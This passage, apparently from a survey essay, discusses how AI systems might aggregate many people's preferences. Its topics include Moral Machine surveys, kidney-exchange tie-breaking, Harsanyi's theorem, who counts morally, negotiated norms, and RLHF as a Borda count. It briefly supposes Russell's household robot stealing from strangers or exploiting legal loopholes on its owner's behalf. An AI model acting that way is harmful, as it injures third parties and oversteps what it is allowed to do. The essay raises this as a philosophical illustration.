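Even if a perfect survey found that nearly everyone wants cars to spare the young, such a rule would conflict with the 2017 guidelines of Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving. According to Awad and colleagues, the guidelines prohibit any distinction based on personal features, including age. They put human life above animal life, as the public does, and leave open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many.

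Awad and colleagues write that public preferences "should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of ethical policy", and they don't argue that the commission should have followed them. They would still ask the public, because people won't buy self-driving cars, or accept them on the roads, if they find the rules repugnant. A government that refuses to give children priority will have to explain why, and should expect a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child.

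This is a good reply, because how angry people will be is a fact about people, and a survey can help predict it whether or not the anger is justified. But the researchers haven't always kept to this use. In the same article, they look forward to machines that "unerringly follow these moral preferences", and three of them helped to build the voting system. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) criticises this move from describing people's choices to using them to automate decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that the website was originally meant to help understand how people decide.

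Their best defence is that the law would override the vote. If the German rule were law, their system could never use age in Germany and would decide only what the rule left open, such as whether to swerve to save more people. That is sensible where a legislature has acted. But in 2018, Awad and colleagues knew of no official guidelines other than Germany's, so almost everywhere else the vote would have decided everything.

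The survey's designers also made some ethical decisions before anyone voted. The Moral Machine never asked about race, and *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that leaving it out is itself an ethical choice. Bigman and Gray imagine a version that forced people to choose between black and white victims. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars. Most people would agree with leaving race out, and anyone who does already accepts that some preferences shouldn't count, however common they are.

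### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Germany's commission ruled out age as a factor for cars, but American kidney policy already took some account of it, according to *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020). The paper is about kidney exchanges, which help patients whose willing donor is incompatible, for example because of blood type. Two such patients can swap donors, and larger groups can exchange donors in a cycle. A computer program searches for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants.

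Sometimes several sets tie. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor with type B, while two patients have type B and donors with type A. The first patient can swap donors with either of the others, so one of those two will not get a kidney. The standard program's choice between them depends on details of the software. Freedman and colleagues wanted to base the choice on moral judgments instead.

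The researchers first asked 100 people which features of patients a kidney policy morally ought to consider and which it ought to ignore. Eighty said it should consider age and ten said it should ignore it, but the researchers had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised the first number. The next most popular features were health-related behaviour and general health. The researchers combined these three features to create eight imaginary patients, and asked 289 other people to choose between the patients in each of the 28 possible pairs.

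They then used the answers to calculate a weight for each patient. If two patients have weights *a* and *b*, the chance that a random participant picks the first is *a*/(*a* + *b*).

| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Other health problems | How often people chose this patient | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 1 a month | None | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
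| 30 | 5 a day | None | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 a month | None | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 a day | None | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

The adapted program first finds the largest possible number of transplants. Among the sets of swaps that reach this number, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total weight. It never accepts fewer transplants to help a patient with a higher weight, because nobody had asked participants whether one young patient was worth two old ones.

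Noothigattu and colleagues objected to adding the weights up. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, the young patient's weight will be nine times the old one's, but that doesn't make the young patient nine times as valuable. Adding the weights anyway can change who gets treated. Suppose the program must choose between treating the first and last patients in the table and treating the second and third. The first and last have a total weight of 1.003 and the second and third only 0.339, so the program chooses the first and last. Freedman and colleagues also tried weights that kept the same order but were almost equal, running from 1 down to 0.993. With those, the program chooses the second and third patients, whose total is 1.997 against 1.993.

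In the paper's simulations, however, the choice of weights made very little difference overall. The results depended mainly on the order of the patients, so cases like this one were probably rare.

Using weights at all made a large difference to some patients. Freedman and colleagues simulated five years of a kidney exchange twenty times with each program. Both programs matched about 62% of patients overall. The standard one matched every type of patient at about that rate, while the adapted one matched the most favoured type nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the change affected pairs that were already hard to match, such as those where the patient has type O blood. Although the weights only broke ties, they could give a 70-year-old heavy drinker with type O blood a much lower chance of a transplant.

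Bigman and Gray's objection applies here too, because participants had to pick a patient and could not ask for a coin toss. The first survey partly addresses it, since people could say that a feature should be ignored. But the ten people who wanted to ignore age were outnumbered, so age was included.

Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their weights in a real exchange. Their participants were online workers, who may not resemble the public. A real system would also need to distinguish more than two ages, take advice from doctors, and give patients and donors a role. They offer the method as proof that such a system is technically possible.

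### Asking the same people again

All of these methods assume that people would give the same answers on another day. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues tested this with kidney patients in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024). Three of them had worked on the tie-breaking weights.

Boerstler and colleagues ran two studies, each with up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants made 60 choices between two patients. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered so that participants would be less likely to recognise them. In the larger study, the patients differed in how many years of life they would gain, how long they had waited, how many elderly dependents they had, how much they could work afterwards, and how overweight they were. The researchers analysed answers from the 52 participants, out of 82, who had answered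 at least half of the questions.

When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. For the three controversial pairs, this fell to between 86% and 88%. Across both studies, Boerstler and colleagues report that participants changed around 10% to 18% of their answers on controversial pairs. All but five of the 52 people changed their answer on at least one repeated pair.

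These percentages overstate how consistent people are. The usual answer is the one a person gave more often, so the score can't fall below 50%, and someone who answered twenty times by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average. If a person gives their usual answer 86% of the time, their answers in two surveys would differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

People took longer over their unusual answers, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one pair, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain them. People changed their minds most when, judging by their other choices, they gave the two patients nearly equal priority. The study can't establish the cause, but people seem to waver when they find a decision hard.

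### What unstable answers do to a rule

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and checked how often each person's models predicted the same choice across all possible pairs of patients. For comparison, they did the same with a simulated participant who always followed a fixed list of priorities.

| Models compared, larger study | Average agreement |
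| --- | --- |
| Same person, different sessions | 79.6% |
| Different people | 73.4% |
| Simulated participant, different sessions | 88.6% |

Models fitted to the same person's answers on two different days would therefore give different answers on about a fifth of all pairs. Even the simulated participant's models differed on 11% of pairs, because one session provides too few answers to identify a rule exactly. The remaining nine percentage points suggest that people's priorities shift between sessions.

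Boerstler and colleagues were surprised that people agreed with themselves only about six points more than they agreed with strangers. The true gap is probably larger, because the models used to compare different people drew on all of each person's sessions, while those used to compare a person with themselves drew on one session each and so contained more error.

Some of this instability cancels out when researchers combine many people's answers, but it can also reverse a result. Imagine that 60 out of 100 people lean towards patient A but choose A only 70% of the time, while the other 40 always choose B. A single survey would give A 42 votes on average and B 58. Averaging models, as described earlier, has a similar effect, because someone who wavers gets smaller weights and so less influence. People may waver because they see good reasons on both sides, and it isn't obvious that they deserve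 less say, though one could defend the smaller weights as a way to give more say to people who feel strongly.

People's answers change on close cases, but researchers can't leave those cases out, because they reveal the most about how people trade one feature against another. If everyone agrees that a patient who would gain 20 years should come before one who would gain five, researchers learn little about that trade-off. Changing answers also affect active learning, in which a program chooses each question according to how informative the answer is likely to be. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that researchers should consider how variable people's answers are likely to be before using active learning.

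Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating the questions on different days when the stakes are high. That would at least separate firm views from passing ones, but it wouldn't show what to do when someone remains divided. They may be indifferent between the two patients, in which case their changing answers are consistent, but the choice still matters to the patients. A program could toss a coin in such cases instead of treating a slight preference on one day as a moral judgment.

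This evidence is limited because the samples were small and mostly American, many participants dropped out, and none had anything at stake. Doctors or kidney patients might give more stable answers, or less stable ones because they know what the decision means.

### Showing who loses

More recent work focuses less on collecting answers and more on how the resulting rule affects people who disagree with it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) assumes, like the kidney studies, that each person's preferences can be written as a set of weights on features. It then summarises all of a system's decisions as a list of how much of each feature they deliver, compared with choosing at random. Multiplying each entry by a person's weight for that feature and adding the results shows whether that person gains or loses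 by their own standards.

Suppose a kidney program picks patients who will gain two more years of life than patients chosen at random, but who have waited half a year less. Someone who gives both features a weight of 1 scores the program at 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Someone who gives years gained a weight of 0.1 and waiting time a weight of 1 scores it at 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so they would prefer random choice. A designer can look for the program with the highest total score, or for the one with the highest total among programs that keep everyone's score above a chosen limit. Wojtowicz and colleagues apply the method to real preferences about kidneys, charitable food, trolley problems and chatbots' answers.

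They also consider people who misreport their preferences to get their way. A voter who exaggerates how much they care about one feature can pull an average towards their view, but gains nothing by doing so if the system takes a simple vote on each decision.

Developers usually train chatbots without addressing these questions. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that standard RLHF pools everyone's comparisons anonymously, and they cite research showing that this can give minority groups too little weight. Pooling could also affect differences between cultures. A model trained on answers from all three of the Moral Machine's clusters would learn a single preference for sparing the young, probably too strong for most Eastern respondents and too weak for most Southern ones. A language model might still pick up cultural differences from the text it learned from, but training on pooled comparisons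 does little to make it reproduce them. Training a separate model for each country would preserve the differences, including the stronger preference for sparing high-status people in unequal countries.

Even a method that tracks every participant's gains and losses counts only the people whose preferences it has. In surveys about kidney allocation, a participant "loses" when the program departs from their idea of fairness. The patient who doesn't get the kidney loses much more, but that loss isn't counted unless the patient took the survey.

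## One machine for many people: whose preferences count and how to add them up

A machine can affect many people it wasn't built to serve, such as the patient who doesn't get the kidney. In *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines Robbie, a household robot that considers only the preferences of its owner, Harriet. If Harriet cares nothing for other people, Robbie might steal from online bank accounts on her behalf. Holding her liable for the thefts would only give it a reason to steal undetectably. Even a law-abiding Robbie would push ahead in queues and find many other legal ways to benefit Harriet at someone else's expense. Russell thinks people mostly don't exploit such loopholes because they understand the moral principle behind a rule, or because they aren't ingenious enough to find them.

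In *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review of the book on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson replies that Robbie would find it hard to steal or cheat if most people had robots too, because their robots would watch for violations. That might protect people who own robots, but not people who can't afford one.

Russell says Robbie should take into account the preferences of everyone it affects, but he leaves open how to weigh them against one another.

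### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding people's preferences together comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, AI researchers use it to argue that a machine serving many people should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. It needs four assumptions:

- Each person's preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's consistency conditions, so numbers can represent them.
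- The machine's preferences meet the same conditions.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the machine, and if everyone is indifferent, the machine is too.
- Everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is.

Harsanyi proved that the machine's utility for any outcome *x* must then be

U(*x*) = w₁U₁(*x*) + w₂U₂(*x*) + … + wₙUₙ(*x*)

where U₁ is the first person's utility, w₁ is the weight the machine gives that person, and the weights are the same for every outcome.

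To see why the result is a sum, suppose a robot can cook dinner for Alice, Bob, both or neither, and each person cares only about their own dinner. In one gamble, the robot tosses a coin and cooks for both on heads and for neither on tails. In another, it cooks for Alice on heads and for Bob on tails. Each person has a 50% chance of dinner either way, so both are indifferent between the gambles, and the robot must be indifferent too.

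If cooking for neither scores 0, the first gamble is worth half the score for cooking both dinners. The second is worth half the score for Alice's dinner plus half the score for Bob's. Since the two gambles are worth the same, the score for both dinners must equal the sum of the two separate scores. Similar gambles show that each person's contribution is a fixed weight times their utility.

Someone who cares about equality can object to the step about the gambles. The first gamble leaves Alice and Bob equal however the coin lands, while the second always leaves one of them hungry. Under Harsanyi's assumptions, the robot can't prefer the first gamble for that reason. A defender can reply that if Alice minds eating while Bob goes hungry, her utility already reflects that, and if neither of them minds, choosing the more equal gamble would benefit nobody.

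### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights or explain how to compare Alice's gain with Bob's. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) contains an example that shows how these two gaps are connected. A robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0.

| What the robot does | Alice | Bob | Total | Total if we multiply Bob's numbers by 10 |
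| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives Alice the cake | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Splits it | 20 | 20 | 40 | 220 |
| Gives Bob the cake | 0 | 30 | 30 | 300 |

With equal weights and the original numbers, the robot splits the cake. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's method lets us choose the scale for each person, so we could also write Bob's utilities as 300, 200 and 0, and they would predict the same choices. With those numbers, equal weights give him the whole cake. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning until someone puts Alice and Bob on the same scale, and we can't do that just by observing their choices.

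Harsanyi argued for equal weights. He asked which arrangement someone would choose if they had an equal chance of turning out to be any of the people involved. A person who maximised expected utility would choose the arrangement with the highest average utility. This is a natural way to be impartial, but the person still has to judge whether being Bob with half a cake would be better than being Alice with half a cake.

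A designer could instead set each person's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at 1. This treats the gap between worst and best as equally important for everyone, which it often isn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention a case where one person finds wearing a mask inconvenient and another will become severely ill if the first doesn't wear one. If those were the only outcomes, this scale would give the inconvenience as much weight as the illness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that the illness should count for more, and they argue that any such comparison needs a moral justification, which utility theory can't supply.

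A rough comparison of how strong people's preferences are is sometimes enough. If one of Bob's original points matters anywhere between half and twice as much as one of Alice's, splitting the cake is still best. Sen developed a general theory of such partial comparisons. Designers can avoid comparing strengths by using only people's rankings, but then they face Arrow's theorem and the other difficulties of voting.

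More fundamentally, some people may have no utility function to put on a scale. Someone choosing between life as a musician and life as a lawyer may find neither better, even if the law firm raises its offer slightly. If the two lives had been equally good, the raise would have made law the better option. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call such options incomparable, and Harsanyi's first assumption rules them out.

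### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's fourth assumption is also unrealistic, because people disagree about what will happen as well as about what they want. Critch and Russell show that when people's predictions differ, a machine that gives fixed weights to their preferences can leave everyone worse off by their own estimates.

Suppose nobody has seen the cake yet. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that it is red, and Bob thinks there is a 10% chance. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. But the robot could agree in advance to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to splitting the cake.

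No fixed weights can produce the bet. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds of the total, the robot splits the cake whatever its colour. Outside that range, one of them gets the whole cake whatever its colour. Even at the two boundaries, they can't both expect 27.

A robot can carry out the bet by multiplying each person's starting weight by the probability they gave to what it then observes. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the new weights are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob, a ratio of 9 to 1. With 90% of the weight on Alice, giving her the cake scores 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3. Alice gets the whole cake, because the ratio describes their priority rather than their shares. If the probabilities had been 60% and 40%, the robot would still have split the cake, because giving it all to Alice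 would have scored only 18, compared with 20 for splitting it.

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) develop the result for a machine that makes many decisions. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for another, with each person judging by their own beliefs. They prove that a machine with a Pareto optimal policy must keep shifting weight towards whoever better predicts its observations. If Alice won a second bet at the same odds, she would have 81 times Bob's weight, but if Bob won it, their weights would be equal again. When people agree about the probabilities, the weights stay fixed, which gives Harsanyi's formula as a special case.

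Critch hoped that such policies would make it easier for rival countries to share one powerful AI system instead of racing to build two. But in the example, the bet always produces a total of 30, while splitting the cake always produces 40. Alice and Bob together expect 54 from the bet, so at least one of them is badly mistaken. If the robot refused the bet, it would overrule what both of them want, but accepting it would take advantage of somebody's error.

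This matters more for a machine that serves millions of people. Those whose schools or newspapers had misinformed them would make worse predictions, and the machine would gradually give their interests less weight, including in decisions unrelated to those predictions. Critch and Russell also assume that people know each other's beliefs before they agree and don't change their own as a result. They acknowledge that the scheme works only if the losers keep to the agreement.

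### Cruelty, envy and competition

Some preferences seem to deserve no weight even when we know exactly what they are. If 2,000 spectators each gain 1 from watching someone suffer a loss of 1,000, the total goes up by 1,000, so maximizing an equally weighted sum would mean putting on the show.

Harsanyi excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the sum, and Russell, in *Provably Beneficial AI*, likewise proposes to "zero out" sadism, pride and envy. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't justify this. If a robot could scratch the cars of two neighbours who loathe each other, each neighbour might lose 1 unit of utility from the damage to their own car and gain 2 from the damage to the other's. Both would then want the robot to do it. A robot that follows unanimous preferences would scratch the cars, but one that ignores spite would not. Harsanyi can apply the theorem to preferences with the spite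 removed, but he needs another reason for removing it.

His reason, in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), was that utilitarians care about other people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt another. This is persuasive, but it is a moral argument about which preferences count. Someone who believes that every preference counts simply because a person has it could reject the argument.

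The exclusion would also be hard to apply. An employee who resents a colleague's higher pay may be envious, or may object to unequal pay for equal work. Either motive would lead to the same complaints, so a machine that learned from behaviour couldn't easily tell whether to discard the preference. People who want a murderer to suffer might call this justice, and Harsanyi's rule would require the machine to decide whether they are right.

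Competition causes trouble even among people who wish each other well. The economist Fred Hirsch wrote about positional goods, whose value to one person depends on how much others have. One person in a crowd can see better by standing on tiptoe, but if everyone does it, nobody sees better and everyone is less comfortable. Suppose ten equally good applicants want one job, and each spends an hour improving their application with an AI assistant. Each still has a one in ten chance, and together they have lost ten hours.

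Ignoring envy would not help here, because each applicant wants the job, not to see the others disappointed. A machine that served all ten could recommend that nobody spend the hour. If each applicant instead had their own loyal assistant, every assistant would recommend spending it, since an applicant who held back alone would fall behind.

### The utility monster and the robot that leaves home

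In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick described a different problem with adding up gains and losses. He imagined a "utility monster" that gains so much more from every resource than other people lose by giving it up that the total is highest when everyone sacrifices everything to the monster. Bob is a milder example in the last column of the cake table, if we suppose that he really does gain ten times as much as Alice.

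One reply is that nobody is like this, but that's hard to know because the machine can't infer the scale of people's preferences from their behaviour, and anyone who would benefit from being thought a monster has a reason to exaggerate. Putting everyone's preferences on a scale from 0 to 1 would stop a monster from dominating the total, but it would also give someone in agony no more weight than someone with a mild preference.

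The machine could instead give more weight to gains for people who have less. If it added the square roots of Alice's and Bob's utilities, giving the monstrous Bob the whole cake would score 17.3 and splitting it would score 18.6, so Alice would get her half. But this breaks the condition that the machine follow unanimous preferences. Suppose Alice and Bob could each have a utility of 40 for certain, or toss a single coin that gives them either 100 each or nothing. Both prefer the coin toss, which is worth 50 each on average. A machine that adds square roots would refuse it, because 40 for certain scores 6.3 per person and the coin toss averages 5.

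Giving everyone's preferences equal weight also creates a problem for robot owners. Harriet may want dinner, but a robot that counted everyone equally would leave her to help people abroad whose needs are much more urgent. Russell calls this the "Somalia problem". He argues in *Human Compatible* that nobody would buy such a robot, so nobody would build one and it would not help anyone. He suggests giving Robbie some extra loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid, and having society compensate her when it wants Robbie's help for others. If loyalty depends on price, though, the preferences of rich owners will count for more.

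Hanson objects that any extra weight for Harriet could bring back the original problem. Suppose an hour of Robbie's work making dinner is worth 1 to Harriet, and the same hour is worth 50 to a hungry stranger. Robbie will stay at home only if her weight is more than 50 times the stranger's. But if her weight is 60 times a stranger's, Robbie would also take something worth 40 to a stranger if that gained Harriet 1.

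A reader commenting on the Overcoming Bias review replied that a machine could treat harming strangers differently from failing to help them, by measuring changes from the current situation. Robbie could then cook dinner but not steal. This solution is sensible, but it adds a rule against harm that no set of weights in Harsanyi's formula can express. Someone would also have to choose the starting point, which is easy with a bank account but harder when the present distribution is the result of theft.

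### Who counts

All of these calculations start from a list of people who have standing, meaning that their preferences or interests count. Seth Baum, in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), argues that designers who want an AI to follow society's views have to choose this list themselves, because the AI has no such views to follow until they decide whose views to include, how to find out what those views are and how to combine them. Each of these decisions is ethical, and different answers can lead to very different machines.

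A vote can't settle whose preferences count, because the designers must first decide who votes. Suppose a village of 100 people is deciding whether the 500 hens on a nearby factory farm should count. If only the villagers' preferences matter in this decision, they may well leave the hens out. If the hens' interests matter too, the hens will probably be included. Either way, the result is likely to match the group the designers started with.

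A company has stronger commercial reasons to count its users' preferences than anyone else's, which is why Robbie robbed strangers. Counting all the citizens of a country would protect Harriet's neighbours, but the machine could still send the country's pollution across the border. Counting everyone alive, as Yudkowsky proposed, avoids favouring one nationality over another. But some people, such as infants, can't report their preferences, so somebody has to judge what is in their interests.

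Future people are harder to include. Russell's machine learns preferences from behaviour, and people who don't exist yet have no behaviour to learn from. Their number also depends on what the machine does, whereas Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed population. The machine might have to choose between a future with 10 people at a wellbeing of 8 each, which has the higher average, and one with 100 people at 1 each, which has the higher total (100 against 80). If future people outnumber the living by a thousand to one, giving them equal weight could require the living to make large sacrifices for a tiny gain to each future person, while leaving them out would allow the living to use up whatever resources they liked.

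Animals reveal preferences through their behavior, as when a hen avoids a painful floor. But Russell's first principle covers only human preferences, so under it a hen's suffering matters only as far as people mind it. Many people do mind, though many of them also buy the cheapest eggs. Someone who thinks a hen's pain is bad regardless of how people feel about it will want to count hens directly, and will then have to weigh that pain against people's enjoyment of eggs.

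Baum points out that designers who reject voting and give the machine a moral theory still have to decide who counts. If the theory is utilitarian, they must decide whether to include animals, future generations and perhaps the AI itself. He argues that these choices can matter more than whether the machine follows society's views, and the example of the hens suggests he is right.

### Principles that different people could accept

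Gabriel prefers choosing principles fairly to searching for the true morality, because even thoughtful, well-informed people disagree about morality. A company that built one contested moral theory into a widely used AI would be imposing it on everyone else. He looks for principles that people with different beliefs could endorse on reflection.

One way to find such principles is to look for what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, where people accept the same principle for different reasons. A Muslim, a Confucian and an atheist may disagree about why torture is wrong and still all want an AI to refuse to help with it. Gabriel thinks human rights could supply such principles for AI, because many traditions contain support for them.

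He also considers Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles for AI without knowing who they will turn out to be or which moral beliefs they will hold. They can't favour their own religion or income group, so the principles they choose have some claim to be fair. They would have strong reasons to want the AI to be safe and to remain under human control, since any of them could be among its victims. They might also want its benefits to reach the worst off. Gabriel's third route is social choice, which combines people's actual views through voting or discussion.

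An overlapping consensus would forbid Robbie to steal, but it wouldn't settle whether Robbie should cook dinner or fly to Somalia. The veil of ignorance could settle more of these choices, but there is less agreement about what it implies. Harsanyi and Rawls both asked what people would choose without knowing who they were, and they reached different answers. Suppose one policy leaves 90% of people at a welfare level of 10 and the rest at 1, and another leaves everyone at 6. Harsanyi would choose the first, because its average is 9.1. Rawls argued that people choosing principles for their whole society would protect themselves against the worst position, which favours the second. Whether the first policy is fair to the worst-off 10% depends on how much risk people behind the veil would accept, and a designer has to decide that for them.

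### Norms for each role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose many AI systems, each following norms that the people it affects have negotiated for its particular role, rather than one machine that ranks everything for everybody. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and an assistant would follow standards for being a good assistant, which include respecting other people. A household robot would cook Harriet's dinner because that is its job, but it would not steal for her because nobody else would accept a robot that did.

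Zhi-Xuan and colleagues begin with what the preferences being added up represent. Suppose a company asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that writes out copyrighted stories, and most say yes. The company can add up the answers to learn what people would enjoy, but to learn whether the chatbot should do this, it would have to ask a different question. They suggest that copyright holders might have a veto, because they could reasonably reject a policy that ignored their claims.

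Something similar can happen when annotators judge whether a message is harmful. If most of them miss a certain kind of antisemitic remark, counting every judgment equally will train the model to miss it too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the judgments of the people the harm would affect most, who often also know more about it.

They also doubt that anyone could add up the preferences of all humanity. A single system would have to infer what billions of people want and coordinate the world's production to satisfy them, and economists have long argued that central planners can't do this. Whoever built the system would have enormous power, and governments and investors would press them to use it for narrower ends. Following norms requires less of everyone. A developer who doesn't care about strangers may still accept a rule against harming them, as long as competitors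 accept it too.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer several replies to the worry that negotiation might fail. Designers could ask which norms people would agree to if they bargained, which would take less effort than real negotiations. Where an AI system hardly affects outsiders, people who disagree can use different systems. Where it does affect them, the parties have a strong reason to agree on minimum safety standards. They also think people will agree on norms far more easily than on a single scale for comparing everybody's preferences.

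In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, including Gabriel, extend the idea to institutions. They argue that aligning an AI system with its operator isn't enough if the operator's own goals are bad for people. A user's wish for connection can be reduced to engagement in the app, then to daily active users in the company's reports, and finally to quarterly revenue. They want AI systems and institutions to record what people value and why, using "thick models of value".

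They argue that preferences carry too little information for this. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, a preference model records a difference of taste. It leaves out the groups' reasons, which they could discuss. One group is worried about finding the truth, and the other about protecting people's dignity. Written principles can be too vague. Members of the public who helped write rules for a chatbot produced "The AI should be fun", but it is unclear what that requires in a difficult conversation.

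One of their examples is a moderating system that bans members of a minority for using a slur they have reclaimed. The rule against slurs exists to protect them, so a system that checked whether it could justify the ban to them would make an exception. Another example comes from *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, which asked Americans how a chatbot should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some began by quoting the Bible against it. After an interview with a language model, they named considerations that opponents might share, such as whether she could talk to a mentor with more life experience. Edelman and colleagues report that 89% of participants found both the process and its result fair, even if their own value had not won.

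That is encouraging, but people can agree that she should talk to a mentor and still disagree about abortion. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

### In defence of preferences

Someone who still wants to judge machines by how well they satisfy people's preferences can accept many of these criticisms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish the procedure a machine follows from the standard by which we judge the results, and their objections to central planning apply to the procedure. Robots that stay at home and obey simple norms might satisfy people's preferences better overall than robots that try to calculate the best use of every hour. If so, a utilitarian would want people to build the simple ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that one could defend their norms this way, but prefer to base them on fair agreement.

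Basing an AI's behavior on agreement is difficult because someone has to work out who would agree to what. To predict a bargain between Alice and Bob, a designer needs to know what each of them wants, how much they want it, and what they would get without a deal. The first two are facts about their preferences, so the designer has to solve the same inference problems that made preferences look unsuitable.

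What people would get without a deal matters even more. If Alice already has the whole cake and doesn't need anything from Bob, no agreement that benefits both of them will give him a slice. Future people and hens have nothing to bargain with either. Adding up preferences includes Bob's, and could include the hens', however little power they have. For this reason, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues require a fair starting position or reasons that nobody could reasonably reject. But people disagree about what is fair and reasonable, much as they disagree about how to compare Alice's gain with Bob's.

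Edelman and colleagues rightly argue that correcting preferences for ignorance or addiction requires moral judgments from outside. Harsanyi's exclusion of malice is a good example. But a thick model of value also needs someone to decide which of a person's wishes are values and which are impulses, fads or slogans. A preference is at least the person's own, whereas someone who sincerely wants to win arguments, or to be rich for its own sake, could find that this doesn't count as a value under the model.

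Norms can also be bad. A robot that learned the accepted role of a good servant in a slaveholding society would have learned to return people who escaped. Renegotiating the norms would have helped only if the enslaved took part on equal terms, and the people in charge of the negotiation would have excluded them. A machine that counted the preferences of the enslaved would have had a reason not to return those who escaped.

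Even so, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a good argument based on what people can agree on. Harriet and her neighbours don't need a common scale of utility to forbid Robbie from stealing, and most of what people want from a household robot is about as easy to settle. Norms are less useful when something is scarce and everyone has followed the rules. People with very different values can agree that a hospital shouldn't sell kidneys to the highest bidder or favour one race. But if two patients need the only available kidney, they still have to decide whether ten more years for one patient matter more than five more years for the other, who has waited longer.

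## The reward model as a voting rule

A company that trains a chatbot with RLHF already combines many people's preferences, because it fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons. When annotators disagree, the fitting method determines whose choices prevail. An and Du (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that this happens even when designers intend to stay neutral about how to combine preferences. The method reproduces an eighteenth-century voting rule whose faults are well known.

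### From comparisons to one score

Suppose a chatbot has two possible answers for the user who wants to resign before midnight. Answer A is a finished resignation letter, and answer B first asks whether the user has another job lined up. Of 100 annotators, 55 prefer A and 45 prefer B.

To turn those picks into scores, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It is the Boltzmann formula from earlier, written in terms of the gap between the two answers' scores, r_A and r_B:

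P(an annotator picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

During training, each comparison adds a penalty of log(1 + e^−gap), where the gap is the score of the answer the annotator picked minus the score of the other one. The penalty is 0.13 if the picked answer leads by two points, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the picked answer trails by two. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty. For the 100 annotators, the total is lowest when A leads by 0.2, because the formula then gives 55%, the share who picked A.

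Very different groups of people could produce the same lead. All 100 annotators might slightly prefer A and often pick B by mistake, or 55 might be certain about A and 45 equally certain about B. The Bradley–Terry model has one score per answer and no record of who picked what, so it treats the second group like the first. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes this as treating annotators as interchangeable and their conflicting preferences as noisy observations of a common truth. That is reasonable for arithmetic, where one of two annotators who disagree has probably made a mistake, but less reasonable for deciding whether a chatbot should help an angry person resign.

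### Why the scores follow the Borda count

The voting rule is the Borda count. An answer's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins against a randomly drawn alternative, averaged over people. If the company has unlimited comparisons, and training can give each answer any score independently of the others, the reward model ranks answers in order of their Borda scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell stated this theorem for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). Halpern and colleagues trace its central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

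The proof is short. When the fit is as good as possible, no small change to any answer's score can reduce the total penalty. Calculus shows that this requires, for every answer *y*,

average over opponents *z* of 1 / (1 + e^−(r_y − r_z)) = Borda score of *y*

The left side is the model's predicted win rate for *y*, and the right side is its actual win rate. Both sides count a comparison of an answer with itself as a tie. Since all the answers face the same opponents, answers with equal reward scores have equal predicted win rates, and a higher reward score gives a higher predicted win rate. So an answer with a higher Borda score must also have a higher reward score.

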